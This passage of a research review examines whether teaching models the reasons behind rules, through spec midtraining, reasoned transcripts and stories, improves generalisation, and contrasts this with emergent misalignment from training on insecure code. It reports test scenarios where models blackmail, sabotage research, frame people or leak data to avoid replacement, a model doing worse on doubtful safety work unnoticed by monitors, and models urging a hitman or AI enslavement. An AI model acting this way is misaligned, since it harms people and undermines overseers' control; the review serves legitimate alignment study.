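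Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by keeping a task's safety framing and varying only whether the work is ethically doubtful. If the model worked normally on safety tasks that raised no such doubts, the doubts would explain the drop in effort better than the framing would. The model's silence alone is weak evidence for either explanation. OpenAI's monitors, which were looking for misconduct, mostly missed the drop.

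## What happens when models are taught the reasons behind a behaviour

OpenAI couldn't tell whether ethical doubts had caused its model's worse work. Training experiments can test the effect of a principle more directly, because researchers choose which reasons go into the training data. Suppose researchers train two copies of the shop owner's assistant on the same thousand refusals to write fake reviews. They also train one copy on documents explaining that such reviews mislead buyers, and the other on documents saying that they break a shopping site's rules. The owner then asks each copy for invented testimonials for her own website, where those rules don't apply. The first copy should decline more often than the second if the reasons affected the training, but both should answer alike if only the refusals did.

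### One taste in cheese, two sets of values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with this structure in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Between pre-training and post-training, the researchers added a midtraining stage, in which a model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss its spec.

One experiment used two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first spec attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second to a liking for American things. Two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on documents about a different one of the specs, and then on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items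 in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

However, the documents could have had this effect in two ways. A model trained on many documents about the merits of America may simply become more pro-American, whatever it is trained on afterwards. Or the documents may change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, so that it treats them as examples of the value. The value works as a reason for the preferences only in the second case.

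Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, separate the two effects with a subtraction. Let $T(d,c)$ be how often a model's answers in new areas show the value, where $d$ is 1 if the model trained on the documents and $c$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The quantity of interest is

$$I=\big[T(1,1)-T(0,1)\big]-\big[T(1,0)-T(0,0)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents raise pro-American answers from 40% to 55% in models that never saw the cheese conversations, and from 42% to 75% in models that did. Then $I$ is 33 points minus 15, or 18 points. If the documents had only their general influence, $I$ would be zero.

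Baines and colleagues reran the experiment as closely as they could on six models. For Llama, $I$ was 0.16 with the America documents but indistinguishable from zero with the affordability ones. Of the twelve values of $I$, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five showed no effect. Three of the models were more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese data. Each condition had only one training run, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that models often adopt a value they have read about and only sometimes connect it with the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

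### Reasons, rules and more rules

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and finds evidence that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The researchers count such actions as misaligned, meaning contrary to the developers' intentions.

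The spec for this experiment explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it is risky to argue that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on documents about the spec, then on simple conversations in which the assistant followed it. None of the conversations involved acting as an agent. The table gives the share of test runs in which the models took a misaligned action.

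| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a smaller one to Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models trained with the documents, they measured 3% rather than the original 5% for Qwen2.5, and 11% rather than 7% for Qwen3, so the benefit for Qwen3 may be small. With enough conversations, Qwen3 reached almost zero without documents. The documents discussed self-preservation, the temptation in the test, but the models had to apply what they learned in chat to a long task in which nobody mentioned it.

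Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules to find out whether the reasons mattered or only the amount of guidance. One gave the rules alone, another added the values behind each rule, and the third added more detailed subrules, making it about as long as the second. Reasons and subrules both lowered misalignment. They differed most clearly in their effect on policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Policy misuse appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The figures for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

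Someone looking for a loophole can find one in almost any rule, but this is harder if they keep the rule's purpose in mind. The policy misuse results are what one would expect if the models were using the purposes to interpret the rules. The success of the subrules is a reason for caution, though, because it shows that much of the improvement didn't require reasons.

### The same conduct with and without its reasons

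In *Model Spec Midtraining*, the reasons came before the examples of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put the reasons in the examples themselves. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs on three tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. After they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong, it still misbehaved in 15% of runs.

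They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of transcripts. In the original set it often ignored the chance to misbehave, while in the new one it was more likely to discuss the option and explain why it was wrong. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%. A larger set, of 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

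Since the assistant resisted temptation in every transcript, resisting it can't be what made the new ones so much more effective. The explanations are the obvious candidate, although the extra instruction may also have changed the tone or made the assistant more cautious. (These were explanations addressed to the user. The models had no private reasoning in this training.)

Another set of training data looked much less like the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about the character and values it wants Claude to have. The assistant has no tools and no stake in the outcome. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The result depended on more than the topic. When the researchers left out the step in which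 Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it, misconduct rose to 19%, almost what it had been without the training.

A system that only continued familiar patterns should have benefited most from training on near-copies of the test scenarios. Models trained this way did learn to behave well in similar situations, but the improvement didn't extend far beyond them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on near-copies.

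This is fairly good evidence that what carried over from the advice to the tests was more general than a habit. It could be a principle, such as not using people's secrets to coerce them, or a picture of the assistant's character.

### When the AI isn't called Claude

Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the scenario called the AI Claude, and considerably more often when it used other, randomly chosen names.

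Sabotage is equally wrong whatever the saboteur is called, so this is a failure of stability. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in such stories. The name Claude partly counteracted this by evoking the character the developers had trained. A model might take an unfamiliar name as a sign that it is writing fiction, and a writer with firm principles can still invent a villain. But an agent connected to real tools would do damage by acting out such a story.

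If expectations about AI characters cause misconduct, changing those expectations should reduce it. Training base models on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably significantly reduced misconduct, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail or the other tests. A large collection of such stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions, so they could have taught principles too. After this kind of training, models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?", which suggests that they had learned about a character without fully identifying the assistant with it.

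OpenAI had less success with stories. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that make the right choice with one trained on the same number about AIs that make the wrong one. Both models then had reasoning training but no safety training. On questions resembling the documents, the model that had read about good AIs gave better answers. On realistic conversations and tasks, the two mostly behaved about equally well, and in one conversational test the model that had read about bad AIs did better. So a model doesn't simply become whatever kind of AI it has read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the models more alert to the issue.

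### Rules that nobody demonstrated

An experiment designed to make reasons fail tests them better than one designed to show that they help. For such a test, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A set of rules called the Charter requires a crew to be skilled enough, to have made fewer than three voyages that week and to hold any required specialty. Among qualifying crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and further rules break ties. The Charter never mentions cost, whereas the rival motive, Coin, is to hire the cheapest crew.

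The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, first trained on 190 million tokens of text, half of it documents about clerks who follow the Charter. It then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the Charter and Coin favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, it chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a version trained on unrelated documents and 5% for one trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined how the model generalised from ambiguous demonstrations.

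The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted and the clerk hired the cheapest crew, the model that had read about the Charter followed it only 13% of the time.

The 2% figure understates the evidence against the Charter, because the other 8,028 demonstrations fitted both motives equally well. Every demonstration that distinguished between the motives favoured Coin. Any reasonable observer of such a clerk would conclude that he cared about money, whatever the manuals said. Still, the result shows that documents can't be relied on to protect a motive from contrary demonstrations, which real training data may well contain. Documents can still reduce the effect. In the email test, when 2% of the conversations went against the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of runs with the documents and 65% without them.

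Another experiment tested models on rules that were covered in the documents but never demonstrated. The demonstrations now always followed the Charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew ever decided the outcome. All the models learned those five almost perfectly. On cases decided by the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The benefit was smaller when the documents only described the two rules, without working through examples.

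These results are evidence against the hope that describing a rule is enough to make a model follow it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of teaching reasons, because nobody could work out the two untested rules, the weekly limit and the preference for crews with more deferrals that quarter, from the other five. By contrast, anyone who understands the principle against misleading buyers can see that it covers invented testimonials. A closer test would leave out cases that follow from the purpose of the rules, and check whether models taught that purpose handle them better than models taught only the rules.

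The stress test also produced a clear case of a model that could state a principle but didn't act on it. After being given the 164 contrary demonstrations, the model still answered questions about the Charter as well as before and still stated a preference for following rules over maximising profit. In a separate experiment with reward training, a reasoning model sometimes quoted Charter phrases it could only have learned from the documents, then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

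### Insecure code and the character who writes it

Much of the support for the character explanation comes from models that learned to behave badly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security vulnerabilities into its code without telling the user. The trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

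Training a model to write code with security holes, such as an insecure file-copying program, can also lead it to praise slavery, though no sensible principle connects the two. Marks and colleagues explain this with their persona selection model. In their account, people who secretly sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on sabotage makes the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant, including on unrelated topics.

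As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is malicious. Suppose also that when a user asks for ordinary code, a malicious assistant leaves a security hole in half of its replies, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 5%. Each insecure reply multiplies the odds by 10, so after three the odds are about even.

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to teach a computer security class. Both assistants would almost always provide it, so the reply is no evidence of malice and the odds stay at 1 to 999. This matches Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same insecure code, but with such requests added, showed no similar misalignment in ordinary tests.

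*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a general method. It places an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example and leaves the instruction out at test time. In one demonstration, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals. Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code.

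Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on character. Training changes a model more when the text surprises it. If a Spanish reply has a probability of 0.001, its loss is $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05, so making the model speak Spanish in general would reduce it very little. This explanation and the persona account predict the same result for insecure code, because an instruction that makes sabotage unsurprising also makes it uninformative about the assistant's character.

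Other findings fit the persona account more closely. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, but they may suggest an eccentric or contrary speaker. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that could make well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, or restore misaligned models almost to normal. The web pages that activated those features often contained stories about villains.

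Critics prefer an explanation that relies less on human traits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should use measures of similarity to study how training data generalises before they attribute personalities to models. The models' sensitivity to format supports this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in normal tests, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. Someone's character doesn't usually depend on the format of a reply. Dubiński and colleagues propose that models learn "conditional personas" that particular cues trigger. This fits the results, but "character" becomes a weaker explanation as personas depend more on superficial cues.

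Inoculation has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues went back to models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When they framed unrelated questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. If the model had fully grasped that the code was innocent, a classroom should have made nothing worse. In another experiment, they used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Some of the trained models later identified themselves as Hitler when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. The opposite instruction had much the same effect as the original because it resembled it. (The resemblance need not be only verbal. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the model's internal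 states predicted which prompts would revive a suppressed behaviour better than similarity between the texts did.)

### A principle or a character

Emergent misalignment makes it harder to treat the encouraging results as evidence that models reason from principles. If training on sabotaged code can lead a model to write as a villain would, training on thoughtful advice can presumably lead it to write as a decent person would, and a decent person wouldn't blackmail anyone either. The cheese experiment fits both explanations, because a model that applies the value of affordability and a model that imitates a thrifty person will both choose the cheaper painting. The results of the email test and the difference between 15% and 3% in *Teaching Claude Why* also fit both explanations.

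The effect of the AI's name favours the character explanation, since a principle that applied to everything the model wrote should have survived a change of name. The stress test is evidence against that explanation, because evoking the character should have helped if the documents had mainly taught the model a character. Neither reminding a model that had read about the Charter to act as an AI dispatcher nor telling it to follow the Charter by name made much difference. Only stating the rules in full helped, but this isn't evidence of a working principle either, because the model could then follow the rules in its context.

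Both explanations can be true at once, as they are of the novelist's clerk who returns the wallet. A model may reason from a principle only while writing as a character who holds it, and on the mechanism reading that could still be principled reasoning. The explanations differ on what makes the model generalise from the training examples to a new case, and on that question they make different predictions.

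A model that has learned a principle should apply it to whatever the principle implies, while one that has learned a character should also pick up traits that tend to go with it in people. Researchers could look for traits that usually accompany a value but don't follow from it. For example, thrifty people may tend to be punctual or to dislike parties. If documents about affordability also made a model punctual, it would have learned a character. If its preferences changed wherever price was relevant and nowhere else, a principle would be the better explanation.

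The two copies of the shop owner's assistant would provide another test. The documents for both should describe the same honest, considerate assistant, with the same name and manner, and differ only in why it refuses to write fake reviews. Suppose the copy taught to refuse out of concern for buyers also refused to write the testimonials for the owner's website, while the copy taught to refuse because of the shopping site's rules wrote them. A difference in character could hardly explain that result. The researchers should then change the assistant's name to see whether each copy still gives the same answer.

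Researchers could also test this inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of internal directions associated with personas before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout that training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Researchers could block the corresponding directions while a model learns from the documents about buyers. If the model still declined to write the testimonials but wrote reviews for a staff exercise, it would have learned the reason by some means other than a change of character.
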